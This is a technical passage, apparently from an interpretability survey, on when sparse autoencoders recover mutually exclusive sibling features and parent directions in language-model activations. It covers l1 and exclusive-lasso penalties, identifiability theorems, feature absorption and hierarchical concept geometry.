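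The reconstruction stays exactly the same, and the length of atom $j$ changes only by an amount of order $t^2$. For small $t$, the average l1 penalty changes by

$$t\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sign}(z_i)\, z_j\big] \;+\; |t|\;\mathbb{E}\big[|z_j|\,\mathbf 1(z_i = 0)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens, the sign of zero is zero, and $\mathbf 1(z_i=0)$ is 1 when feature $i$ is off and 0 otherwise. The first term comes from tokens where both features fire, and it can be negative. The second term comes from tokens where $j$ fires without $i$, and it always raises the penalty.

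If $i$ and $j$ are exclusive siblings, the first term is zero, so the l1 penalty rises for either sign of $t$. If they fire independently with nonnegative coefficients, and $i$ fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the two terms are proportional to $p$ and $1-p$, so the penalty rises for both signs only if $p$ is below one half. Exclusive siblings are therefore an easy case for plain l1, but most SAE latents fire on far fewer than half of all tokens, so the penalty usually rises for both signs with independent features too.

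The same test can compare the two penalties across groups. Suppose that among dog tokens, 30% are brown, 20% have another colour and 50% have no colour, and that all strengths are 1. We mix dog's coefficient into brown's with weight $t$. A negative $t$ lowers the l1 penalty on the 30% of tokens that are brown but raises it on the other 70%, so the true atoms survive. It also lowers the exclusive lasso penalty on the brown tokens, but raises it to first order only on the 20% with another colour, because a small coefficient in an otherwise empty group adds only its square. The 30% outweigh the 20%, so the penalty falls when the dog atom tilts towards brown, and the exclusive lasso does not keep the true directions.

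The calculation so far allows negative coefficients. An SAE that tilts atom $j$ towards atom $i$ cannot subtract the excess when $j$ fires alone, so it has to accept a small error there. For a nonnegative code and a small l1 weight $\lambda$, the best tilt is about

$$t \approx \frac{\lambda\;\mathbb{E}\big[z_j\,\mathbf 1(z_i>0)\big]}{2\;\mathbb{E}\big[z_j^2\,\mathbf 1(z_i=0)\big]}$$

For two independent features of strength 1 that each fire on 10% of tokens, with $\lambda = 0.1$, this comes to 0.0056, or a third of a degree. It is zero for exclusive siblings.

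### What l1 identification theory adds

Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, derived the general form of this test, which mixes any number of other coefficients into $z_k$ at once and allows atoms that are not perpendicular. Their sufficient condition applies when the dictionary is a *basis*, with as many linearly independent atoms as dimensions. For every $k$ and every nonzero choice of mixing weights $w$ it requires

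$$\Big|\sum_{l\neq k} w_l u_l\Big| \;<\; \sum_{x:\,z_k=0}\Big|\sum_{l\neq k} w_l z_l\Big|, \qquad u_l = \sum_x \mathrm{sign}(z_k)\,z_l \;-\; (d_l^\top d_k)\sum_x |z_l|$$

The sums over $x$ run over the data. If the condition holds, the true dictionary and its codes are a strict local minimum of the l1 penalty among exact reconstructions.

For one group of exclusive siblings, the first part of $u_l$ is zero because $z_k$ and $z_l$ are never active together. The right-hand side becomes the sum of $|w_l|$ times the total strength of sibling $l$. The inequality then holds whenever $|d_l^\top d_k| < 1$ for every pair, meaning that no two sibling directions lie on the same line. This agrees with the triangle inequality.

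Gribonval and Schnass also showed that a number of examples proportional to $K\log K$ is typically enough for a basis of $K$ atoms that are not too similar, when the coefficients are randomly active and can take either sign. They left open whether their condition is sufficient for dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, the kind SAEs learn.

Showing that the true dictionary is a local minimum guarantees little if there are many local minima. Wang, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*, therefore looked for *sharp* local minima, where the penalty rises at least in proportion to the distance moved. For example, $|v|$ has a sharp minimum at zero, but $v^2$ does not. For dictionaries that are bases, and under fairly general models of sparse coefficients, they proved that if the true dictionary is a sharp local minimum, it is the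 only one, apart from reorderings and sign flips.

Their worked examples include a useful special case. Let $K$ atoms all have the same inner product $\mu$ with one another, and let a random set of $s$ atoms be active at a time with nonnegative coefficients. The true dictionary is a sharp local minimum if

$$\left|\mu - \frac{s-1}{K-1}\right| < \frac{K-s}{K-1}$$

With perpendicular atoms, this condition becomes $s < (K+1)/2$, which is the "less than half the time" rule again. For exclusive siblings, where $s = 1$, it holds for any $\mu$ below 1. For Gaussian coefficients of either sign, the condition is stricter, $\mu\sqrt{s} < (K-s)/(K-1)$. Sixteen atoms that fire one at a time still satisfy it for any positive $\mu$ below 1, but if they fire two at a time, $\mu$ has to be below 0.66. Exclusivity in the data therefore helps identify sibling directions when the directions are similar and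 the coefficients are signed.

Wang and colleagues also give an example in which the true dictionary is a sharp local minimum but not the global one. Two perpendicular atoms are each active on 67% of the data, with nearly equal strengths when they fire together. Many points therefore lie near the diagonals, and a different dictionary has the lowest l1 penalty. The same difficulty arises in the example with "right" and "up", but by the triangle inequality it cannot arise within a single exclusive group.

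These theorems concern bases and exact reconstruction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies a setting closer to SAEs, with nonnegative codes, a constant offset and any number of atoms. Its main result is a condition that every local optimum must meet. The condition relates the angles between one atom and the others to the codes that occur while that atom is off. Roughly, two features with similar directions are unstable if they are never off at the same time, because merging them then has little downside.

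Exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" meet this condition when their directions are perpendicular. They also meet it at any angle if at least half of all tokens contain none of the categories. But Dorrell extends these conclusions to features that sometimes fire together, provided each fires alone on at least one data point. So whether dog ever appears without cat matters more than whether it always does.

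Dorrell also shows that as the dictionary becomes very wide, the optimal code divides the data into ever finer categories until each ray of data has its own atom. This happens because, by the triangle inequality, an atom pointing straight at $x$ has the lowest possible l1 penalty. For two groups with 16 members each, a wide enough dictionary could therefore use 256 atoms for the pairs instead of 32 for the features, and the pairs would also be mutually exclusive.

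### Identifiability when several groups are active

The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues requires every combination of atoms to occur, so it doesn't apply to exclusive siblings. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem does apply if we leave out the parent. Suppose each data point has exactly one active member from each of $k$ groups, all of the same size. If the groups combine freely, the combinations that contain dog have only dog in common, as the theorem requires. With enough data for each combination, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data with at most $k$ coefficients per point must then be the true one, up to order and scale. This holds even if the dictionary isn't required to produce exclusive codes, so here too exclusivity helps as a property of the data, not as a term in the objective.

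The theorem can hold when the data leave out most combinations. For 16 groups of 16 siblings, 32 well-chosen combinations out of $16^{16}$ are enough. For example, 16 of them can take the same-numbered sibling from every group, and the other 16 can move one place further along in each successive group. Any combination from the first set then shares exactly one atom with any from the second. However, the proof requires about $10^{26}$ examples of each combination, so the result only shows what is possible in principle.

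Exclusivity also loosens the requirement on the atoms. The spark condition requires every set of $2k$ atoms to be linearly independent. Garfinkle and Hillar need independence only among the atoms in the union of two combinations that occur in the data. Such a union contains at most two members of any group, so three siblings can lie in one plane, which the spark condition rules out when $k \ge 2$.

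Nelson and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs with imperfect reconstruction. Their theorem requires that, for any given atom, two independent tokens sometimes share that atom and no other. It also requires that, for any two atoms, one token sometimes contains the first and another contains the second, with no atoms in common. Groups that combine freely meet both conditions. Two SAEs must then have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if both reconstruct the data well, each has atoms that are close to perpendicular within the union of two observed codes, and the coefficients vary enough.

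Peng and colleagues show that a dictionary with fewer atoms than there are features still approximately recovers the most common features if its reconstruction error is close enough to the best possible and its sparsity is right. Among other things, the proof assumes that for any two features, each sometimes fires without the other, which is always true of exclusive siblings.

The identifiability result in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also allows the number of features to be unknown and recovers the smallest set of features that explains the data. One of its conditions limits how many features each data point can contain, regardless of which features they are.

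Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, come closest to assuming exclusivity outright. They analyse an SAE with no sparsity penalty whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. One of their examples has three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When the features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. If only the first were active, at 0.7, the encoder would correctly return 0.7, 0 and 0.

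The true features provably become the unique best solution as they grow so rare that almost no input has more than one, provided no two atoms have a positive inner product. A single exclusive group meets the rarity condition, but an activation vector with 30 active groups does not. Siblings whose directions share a common component would violate the inner-product condition.

### From a good optimum to a trained SAE

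All these theorems describe the best dictionary or a local optimum, and training may reach neither. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs with an l1 penalty on 64-dimensional synthetic vectors built from 256 features with random directions. When no feature depended on another, about eight were active at a time. No SAE recovered the whole dictionary, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect. At any setting, at most 3.6% of the features had a close match on average. The learned codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones.

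Training for twice as long at one setting made almost no difference. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained in the usual way on small random batches, also failed to recover the dictionary. The features in this experiment were independent or nested, with no exclusive groups, so recovery might have been better with exclusive siblings. Still, by the first-order test, the runs with independent features should have favoured l1, because each feature fired only about 3% of the time.

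Part of the problem may be that the encoder has to find the code in a single step. Nelson and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. Paired atoms from separately trained TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.61. Allowing negative coefficients, which the synthetic codes contained, raised this to 0.94. Adding a five-step encoder and a penalty that pushed atoms used together towards right angles raised it to 0.999. But on Pythia-160M, the same changes gave 0.80, slightly below the ordinary TopK SAE's 0.81. The more expressive encoder reconstructed the vectors better but did not make the directions more reproducible, and Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability to optimisation.

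### A criterion that uses the groups

The theorems so far need no knowledge of which features are siblings. Tatli and Erdogan (2022), in *Polytopic Matrix Factorization*, prove a result that can use it. They write the data as $Y = HS$, where the columns of $H$ are the atoms and the columns of $S$ are the codes, and assume that every code lies in a known *polytope*, a bounded convex shape with flat faces. The polytope can impose sparsity on chosen parts of the code, including parts that overlap. For groups of siblings, a natural choice is

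$$\sum_{i\in g}|z_i| \le 1 \quad\text{for every group } g$$

This shape is a product of l1 balls, one for each group. It is convex, so, like the exclusive lasso, it allows mixtures such as half dog and half cat.

Their criterion picks a factorisation with the largest determinant of $SS^\top$ among those with codes inside the polytope. The determinant measures how widely the codes spread in every direction. Any other exact factorisation has codes $AS$ for some invertible matrix $A$, and its determinant is $\det(A)^2$ times the original. If the true codes reach the walls of the polytope on all sides, an $A$ that increases the determinant must push some codes outside. The only other factorisations that tie for the largest determinant come from matrices that map the polytope onto itself. If those matrices only reorder coefficients and flip signs, the dictionary is identifiable.

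Tatli and Erdogan make "reach the walls on all sides" precise with a *scattering condition*. The convex hull of the codes (the set of all their weighted averages) must contain the largest ellipsoid that fits in the polytope, and may touch the ellipsoid's surface only where the polytope does. The codes don't have to include the polytope's corners, although for exclusive siblings the corners are the natural examples, with one fully active sibling in each active group.

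They also prove that a polytope is suitable for this method exactly when the only linear symmetries of its corners are reorderings and sign flips. We can check this for groups of siblings:

- Nonnegative groups of any size pass. A linear symmetry keeps the origin fixed, so it must permute the corners that share an edge with the origin. Those corners are the codes with a single coefficient equal to 1, so the symmetry is a reordering.
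- Signed groups of three or more pass. An l1 ball in three or more dimensions is not a product of smaller shapes, so a symmetry can only exchange whole groups or act within them.
- Two signed groups of two fail. Each l1 ball is a square standing on a corner, and the product of two squares is a four-dimensional cube. The cube has symmetries that mix the groups.

One such symmetry sends a code $(z_1, z_2;\, z_3, z_4)$ to

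$$\tfrac12\,(z_1 - z_2 + z_3 + z_4,\;\; -z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4;\;\; z_1+z_2+z_3-z_4,\;\; z_1+z_2-z_3+z_4)$$

It turns $(1,0;\,-1,0)$ into $(0,-1;\,0,1)$, so a fully active, exclusive code stays exclusive. A code with unequal strengths does not. For example, $(1,0;\,0.5,0)$ becomes $(0.75,-0.25;\,0.75,0.25)$, which has two active members in each group but is still inside the polytope. Based on this example, a strict exclusivity rule would reject the second dictionary, and so would the exclusive lasso, whose penalty rises from 0.625 to 1, but the polytope allows both dictionaries. SAE codes avoid this failure because they are nonnegative.

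Knowing the groups helps here. Suppose there are $G$ signed groups of $n$ siblings, and all the groups can be fully active at once. Without knowing the groups, one would have to use a single l1 ball of radius at least $G$ for the whole code. The largest sphere inside that ball has radius at least $\sqrt{G/n}$. The true codes lie within the product of the groups' unit l1 balls, and the largest sphere inside that product has radius only $1/\sqrt n$. With two or more groups, the codes therefore never meet the scattering condition for the single large ball, though they can meet it for the product. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so plain l1 methods might still succeed.

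The theorem is hard to apply to SAEs mainly because it requires linearly independent atoms. This allows no more features than dimensions, and SAE dictionaries usually have many more. One group of 16 siblings would easily meet this limit, but isolating its contribution to an activation vector requires knowing the directions of everything else that is active. The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction and a polytope chosen in advance.

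### How many codes exclusivity rules out

Counting the sets of active atoms that exclusivity allows gives a rough idea of how much it could contribute. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of 16 siblings, with 30 atoms active on each token. Without exclusivity, there are $\binom{16000}{30}$ possible sets, so specifying one takes about 311 bits. With at most one active atom per group, there are $\binom{1000}{30}\,16^{30}$, and specifying one takes only 0.6 bits less. The difference is small because so few atoms are active that about two thirds of randomly chosen sets already contain no two siblings.

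The figures are very different when every group is active. With 30 groups of 16 and one active atom in each, specifying the active atoms takes 120 bits, compared with 158 for an arbitrary set of 30 atoms out of 480. Sparse superposition codes have this structure, which is another reason not to expect their success to carry over to SAEs.

Random sets are the wrong baseline for language because siblings share contexts. A passage about pets, for example, makes both dog and cat more likely. Suppose that the 30 active atoms on a token come from just 100 groups that suit the context. Only about 1% of the possible sets then contain no siblings, and the rule saves 6.6 bits instead of 0.6. The rule is most informative on tokens where siblings fit the same context, but it is also least certain to hold there, because a network is most likely to represent a mixture on those tokens.

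Even if exclusivity constrains each token only slightly, it can rule out some wrong dictionaries over many tokens. With 1,000 groups and random sets, a wrong dictionary whose active atoms were unrelated to the groups would have a two-thirds chance of satisfying the rule on one token, but only about a $10^{-18}$ chance of satisfying it on 100 independent tokens. More tokens would not rule out a wrong dictionary whose codes are also exclusive, as the diagonal code is in the plane.

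## Exclusive siblings and the direction of their parent

So far "animal" has had no direction of its own. Giving it one creates a harder problem, because a dictionary can move part of the parent's direction into the children, and most penalties on codes either stay the same or fall when this happens. This shift is easier when the children are mutually exclusive.

### Shifting the parent and children together

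Suppose every token about an animal contains the vector $p$ for "animal" plus exactly one of the vectors $c_{\text{dog}}$, $c_{\text{cat}}$ and $c_{\text{horse}}$, always with coefficient 1. Choose any vector $v$, add it to the parent and subtract it from every child:

$$p + c_i = (p+v) + (c_i-v)$$

The reconstruction and all the coefficients stay the same, so any penalty on the codes keeps the same value. Since $v$ can be any vector, the vector for "animal" could point in any direction. The data determine only the sums $p + c_i$, and therefore the differences between siblings, such as $c_{\text{dog}} - c_{\text{cat}}$. This ambiguity is wider than the one Peng and colleagues pointed out, in which the children's atoms move only along the parent's direction.

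The argument assumes that the vectors can have any length. If atoms must have length one, the lengths of $p+v$ and $c_i-v$ become the coefficients, and some penalties then depend on $v$, but not in a helpful way. If $p$ and the $c_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the l1 penalty is lowest at $v=-p$, which deletes the parent and leaves one atom for each sum. The exclusive lasso, with the parent in a group of its own, is lowest when the parent's vector is half the average of the sums. The sibling inhibition penalty is zero for every $v$.

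Tokens where the parent fires alone remove this freedom. If a word like "creature" produces just $p$, then $p+v$ with coefficient 1 reconstructs it only if $v=0$. Even a few such tokens break the tie, because the other tokens are indifferent to $v$. ("Goat" is a less reliable example, since the network may have a goat direction too.)

Varying strengths also help identify the parent's direction. Suppose parent and child strengths vary independently, so that dog tokens spread over the plane containing $p$ and $c_{\text{dog}}$, and cat tokens over the plane containing $p$ and $c_{\text{cat}}$. If each token may use only two atoms, each plane needs two atoms lying in it. The planes meet only along $p$, so a dictionary with one atom per child and one extra can give every plane two atoms only if an atom lies along $p$. The children's atoms can still change direction within their planes.

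### How much of the parent a child takes in

Once the parent's atom is fixed, the only unknown for each child is therefore how much of the parent's direction the child's atom contains. The following original calculation assumes that $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the token is $p+c$, the parent's atom is already $p$, and reconstruction is exact.

Let the child's atom point along $c+\alpha p$. At $\alpha=0$ it is the child's own direction, and at $\alpha=1$ it has taken in the whole parent. Scaling it to length one gives

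$$p+c = (1-\alpha)\,p \;+\; \sqrt{1+\alpha^2}\;\frac{c+\alpha p}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

so the parent's coefficient is $1-\alpha$ and the child's is $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. An SAE's encoder can compute both exactly. The parent's latent reads off $p-\alpha c$, which gives 1 when the parent is alone and $1-\alpha$ when the child is present.

| Penalty | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ | Lowest at |
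|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 2 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Group lasso, parent in its own group | 2 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Exclusive lasso, parent in its own group | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sibling inhibition, parent outside the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | no preference |
| Group lasso, parent and child in one group | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| Exclusive lasso, parent and child in one group | 2 | 1.31 | 1 | 1 |
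| Sibling inhibition, parent and child in one group | 1 | 0.56 | 0 | 1 |

None of these penalties has a unique minimum at $\alpha=0$. The l1 penalty favours full absorption because the child never fires without the parent, and tokens where it did were what prevented absorption in the first-order l1 calculation. If the parent has its own group, the group lasso behaves the same way, because each group then has at most one active member.

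The exclusive lasso with the parent outside the sibling group has the penalty

$$\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2+\tfrac12(1+\alpha^2) = 1-\alpha+\alpha^2$$

which is lowest at $\alpha=0.5$. This is an improvement, but the child's atom still ends up about 27 degrees from the child's direction, compared with 45 degrees under full absorption. The competition between siblings plays no part in the result. Only one member of each group is active, so the penalty is plain ridge, which favours splitting the shared part evenly.

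If $p$ and $c$ have an inner product $\rho$ instead of being perpendicular, the best value becomes $(1-\rho)/2$, which is zero only when parent and child point the same way.

Putting parent and child in one exclusive group restores full absorption, because the penalty discourages them from firing together. Top-one selection over that group does the same, because the one atom it keeps has to represent both $p$ and $c$. A designer who groups latents by similarity could easily put parent and child together by mistake, since a parent resembles its children once absorption has begun.

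Both exclusive penalties also needed an added l1 penalty to switch groups off, which again favours absorption. If the exclusive lasso and l1 have equal weights, the total penalty is lowest at about $\alpha=0.71$. The minimum reaches $\alpha=1$ once the l1 weight is about 3.4 times the exclusive lasso weight. Sibling inhibition alone does not favour any value of $\alpha$ here, so adding even a small l1 penalty leads to full absorption.

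Tokens where the parent fires alone don't counteract this. They have the same code at every $\alpha$, so they keep the parent's atom in place without affecting the child's.

### Why exclusive children are easy to absorb into

If dog and cat sometimes fire together, full absorption causes reconstruction error. For the token $p+c_{\text{dog}}+c_{\text{cat}}$, where the parent has strength 1, two fully absorbed atoms would supply the parent's direction twice, and the parent's latent can't subtract the excess because its coefficient can't be negative. The smallest squared error these two atoms can achieve is one third, or 11% of the token's squared length. Exact reconstruction with all three atoms requires an $\alpha$ of at most 0.5. If the siblings are strictly exclusive, such tokens never occur, so full absorption doesn't cause this error.

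So exclusivity, which helps separate dog from cat, also removes an obstacle to merging each of them with animal.

Dorrell concludes that a parent and child are unstable as a pair of features unless they are perfectly aligned. Absorption stabilises them by making them mutually exclusive. The parent's latent then represents "none of the other low-level categories", which effectively makes it one more sibling, such as "other animal". Perfectly exclusive latents can therefore result from absorption, so low overlap between latents doesn't show that the dictionary has found the network's own directions.

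*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) connects absorption to *partial minima*, points where changing the encoder alone or the dictionary alone does not lower the loss. An SAE that reaches a partial minimum may stay there even if a better dictionary exists. Its theorem covers hierarchies in which the parent is active exactly when at least one child is. In one example with four dog breeds, one latent responds only to Border Collies and another to the remaining three.

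### HiPACE and a different kind of absorption

The theory in *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for when absorption occurs, but it uses the word for nearly the opposite of its original meaning. It considers children that collapse into the parent's direction, so that "fruit" survives while "apple", "banana" and "pear" lose their atoms. In the original sense of absorption, the specific latents survive and the general one stops firing.

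Their model has a parent direction $u$ of length one and, for each child, a *residual* direction $r_i$. All these directions are perpendicular. A child's vector is $u+\alpha_r r_i$, where the residual scale $\alpha_r$ is unrelated to the $\alpha$ above. (Zhang and colleagues write it without the subscript.) If $k$ children are active, the activation vector is

$$x = k\,u + \alpha_r\sum_{i \text{ active}} r_i$$

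The objective is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for every nonzero coefficient. With one atom per child, the code is exact and the total is $\lambda k$. With only the parent's atom, the code has one coefficient but misses all the residuals, for a total of $\alpha_r^2k+\lambda$. The parent's atom is at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha_r^2\,k}{k-1}$$

The boundary is $2\alpha_r^2$ for two active children and falls towards $\alpha_r^2$ as $k$ grows. When $k=1$, as with exclusive siblings, the boundary is infinite. Both codes then use a single coefficient, and the child's atom reconstructs the vector exactly, so no penalty weight favours the parent's atom and this kind of collapse cannot occur.

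Exclusive siblings are still subject to the original kind of absorption. The child atoms in this model point along $u+\alpha_r r_i$, so they already contain the parent direction $u$. Zhang and colleagues call this child coding, and it is full absorption in the sense of the previous calculation. For a single active child, child coding needs one coefficient, while a dictionary that kept $u$ and the residuals separate would need two, so the separate dictionary never does better on this objective at $k=1$.

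Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several notions of absorption. Their boundary concerns whether the best dictionary contains only a parent atom. It does not predict whether a child's latent fires on a particular input, or whether a latent fails to fire on some members of its concept, which is what Chanin and colleagues measured.

The formula matched all 30 synthetic settings to within about 5%. This check compared the losses of the two codes, so it confirms the arithmetic and the use of a typical $k$, but it doesn't test what training produces. Trained TopK SAEs came within one step of the predicted sparsity level in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had 16 children per family, the dictionaries kept a parent atom alongside atoms for the residuals.

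The evidence from a real network is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues took families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind, and compared each family's parent and child directions with the atoms of SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. In held-out families, the gap between the parent's score and the average child's score followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 after controlling for family size. Random groups of siblings did not reproduce these correlations.

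However, they developed this measure after their preregistered test had failed. The predicted correlation in that test was −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41, which they traced to family size. It also used family size in place of the number of active children. Each input contained one child, and the formula gives no finite boundary in that case.

In a further experiment, adding the parent's direction to the network's activation vectors raised the parent category's score by a median of 0.0523. Adding a child's direction raised it by the same amount, while a random direction had almost no effect. The family evidently matters to the network's output, but the result does not distinguish a separate direction for "animal" from the part of "animal" that every species shares.

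### Fixing the parent by its angles

Since penalties on codes do not recover the parent's share, one could add an assumption about geometry. The best-known proposal comes from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024). The proposal concerns the last step of a language model, where every token in the vocabulary has an *unembedding vector*. A token's score is the inner product of its unembedding vector with the final activation vector, and higher scores mean higher probabilities.

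Let $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ be a vector that makes animal words more likely when added to the final activation vector. If it represents "animal" and nothing more specific, adding it should not change the odds between "dog" and "cat". The logarithm of those odds changes by

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}^\top\,(g_{\text{dog}}-g_{\text{cat}})$$

where $g$ denotes the unembedding vectors, so this quantity must be zero. Every animal word then has the same inner product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$. From this, Park and colleagues derive relations between the concept vectors, including

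$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \ell_{\text{dog}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \ell_{\text{dog}}-\ell_{\text{cat}}$$

The vector $\ell_{\text{dog}}$ is the whole representation of a dog, including its being an animal. In the notation above, it is $p+c_{\text{dog}}$, the fully absorbed atom. Park and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods should look for $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ and differences such as $\ell_{\text{bird}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}$, because the whole vectors are too similar to separate easily. The H-SAE, a hierarchical sparse autoencoder, builds on this geometry. On this view, neither atom is a false direction for "dog". The practical problem with absorption is that the animal latent no longer fires on dogs.

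If tokens where the parent appears alone have already fixed $p$, requiring the child's own part to be perpendicular to $p$ gives $\alpha=0$. None of the penalties could give this result by themselves.

Without lone-parent tokens, the parent's direction remains partly ambiguous. Suppose the $K$ siblings have perpendicular unit vectors $c_i$ with average $m$. The parent $p$ with children $c_i$ satisfies both relations, but so does the parent $p+m$ with children $c_i-m$. The second parent is the average of all the animal vectors. The two parents are 30 degrees apart for three siblings and 14 degrees apart for sixteen. The relations hold even if $p$ is zero, in which case the network has no separate animal direction and the "parent" is only the average of its children.

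Park and colleagues also prove that categorical concepts such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} form a *simplex*, the general name for shapes like a triangle or tetrahedron. The proof assumes that the attributes are mutually exclusive and that the network can give them any combination of probabilities. The concepts are therefore exclusive, but their activations are graded, and the network must be able to represent mixtures of them. The simplex does not help locate the parent, because subtracting $v$ from every child moves the whole shape without changing it.

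### Evidence for the perpendicular parent

The relations are theorems, but they hold only if vectors with the required effect exist. To test whether they do in the language model Gemma-2B, Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words. Category members left out of the estimation generally had projections close to the predicted value, while random words had projections near zero.

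One test added the difference between the animal and plant vectors to the final activation vector. This raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed those of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. Adding the parent's vector therefore barely changed the odds between its children on average. Many individual pairs of words still shifted noticeably, as the standard deviation of the reptile-mammal change was 1.22.

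The cosine similarity between the parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero throughout the noun hierarchy. This held only after *whitening*, a transformation that rescales the unembedding vectors so that they vary equally in every direction.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening and high dimension produce the result by themselves. With the same code, the critics obtained similar plots for categories of random objects, and for animals in a network with random, untrained unembedding vectors. They explain this with a vocabulary of six tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular after whitening, which is the case where $p$ is zero. Any three of these tokens can form an invented category, and the relations will hold for it if the category is represented by the average of its members, as in Park and colleagues'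 definition. The critics use the sum instead, for which the parent–child relation fails.

The critics also found that joy and sadness were perpendicular, although opposites should presumably point in opposite directions. In reply, Park pointed out that the plot did not use an estimated vector for joy. With that vector included, the similarity between joy and sadness was 0.22. The theory predicts a positive value for siblings because they share their parent's component.

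Park and colleagues then added two controls. In the first, they replaced the true parent with a random category, and the cosine similarity moved far from zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because high dimension alone predicts the contrast. Unrelated vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so if the child and the random parent are unrelated and have equal length, the child minus that parent has a cosine similarity of about −0.71 with that parent.

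In the second, more informative control, they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which destroys the meaning of the categories but keeps every child's words inside its parent's. The similarity stayed near zero, so nesting alone can produce the relation, as the critics' argument suggests. But when they estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all the child's words, the similarity fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled vectors and stayed near zero for the real ones. A likely reason is that real animal words share a component, so the sampled words can stand in for the missing ones. This difference supports a shared animal direction in the unembedding vectors, though not an exact right angle.

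Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation for near-perpendicular parents. Words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near one another in text, and this tendency weakens roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart built vectors from this rule alone and applied Park and colleagues' measurement. The similarities were again close to zero, though not exactly zero even in the model without noise. The network therefore doesn't need a special mechanism for hierarchies to produce this pattern.

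Their theory also predicts that the main directions of variation separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. In an ideal tree, splits at the same level are equally strong, so their directions are determined only up to a rotation among themselves. A direction found from the word statistics of such a tree could therefore mix "bird versus fish" with "flower versus tree".

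Requiring $p$ and $c$ to be perpendicular could still be useful when they are only approximately so. If their true inner product is 0.1, the requirement puts the child's atom about 6 degrees off. The exclusive lasso's atom was 27 degrees off, and the fully absorbed atom was 45 degrees off.

The larger gap in the evidence is that SAEs usually work on activation vectors from inside the network, with the ordinary inner product, whereas Park and colleagues' whitening applies only to the final layer. They leave the geometry of internal layers as an open question. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that Park and colleagues' method handles only concepts that a single token can express, which excludes pairs such as Babe Ruth and baseball player. Near-perpendicularity is therefore an assumption for the activation vectors that SAEs decompose, since it was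 found in whitened unembedding vectors.

### Conditional orthogonality

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) turns the idea into a condition on dictionaries. It assigns every concept to a level of a hierarchy and calls a dictionary *conditionally orthogonal* if

$$d_i^\top d_j = 0 \quad\text{whenever } i \text{ and } j \text{ are on different levels}$$

Atoms on the same level may have any angle between them, so dog and cat can be similar. The definition is meant to paraphrase Park and colleagues' result, but it differs in two ways. First, their $\ell_{\text{dog}}$ is not perpendicular to $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, so the atom for dog has to represent the difference between them. Second, the new condition also applies across branches, so "plant" must be perpendicular to the atoms for dog and every other species.

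Conditional orthogonality is an assumption, and the true features in the synthetic data experiments satisfy it by construction. It rules out absorption once the parent is known, since a child's atom along $c+\alpha p$ is perpendicular to $p$ only when $\alpha=0$. It does not determine whether the parent's direction is $p$ or $p+m$, because both dictionaries satisfy it.

MP-SAE, the SAE proposed in the same paper, encodes a vector by *matching pursuit*. It picks the atom that best matches the vector, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents this as a way to promote conditional orthogonality.

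The absorption example suggests that this may not be enough. For the token $p+c$, matching pursuit picks the child's atom first at any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, because that atom has the larger inner product with the token. After one step the squared error is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1+\alpha^2}$$

which is 1 at $\alpha=0$ and zero at $\alpha=1$. A second step makes the code exact at $\alpha=0$ too, but leaves the fully absorbed dictionary just as good. A perpendicular remainder doesn't imply perpendicular atoms.

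A more direct method is to penalise the squared inner product between the parent's and child's atoms, which is $\alpha^2/(1+\alpha^2)$. This cannot remove absorption completely while there is an l1 penalty, because near $\alpha=0$ the l1 penalty falls in proportion to $\alpha$, while the new penalty grows only in proportion to $\alpha^2$. But if the new penalty has ten times the weight of the l1 penalty, the best $\alpha$ is about 0.05, which tilts the child's atom by less than 3 degrees.

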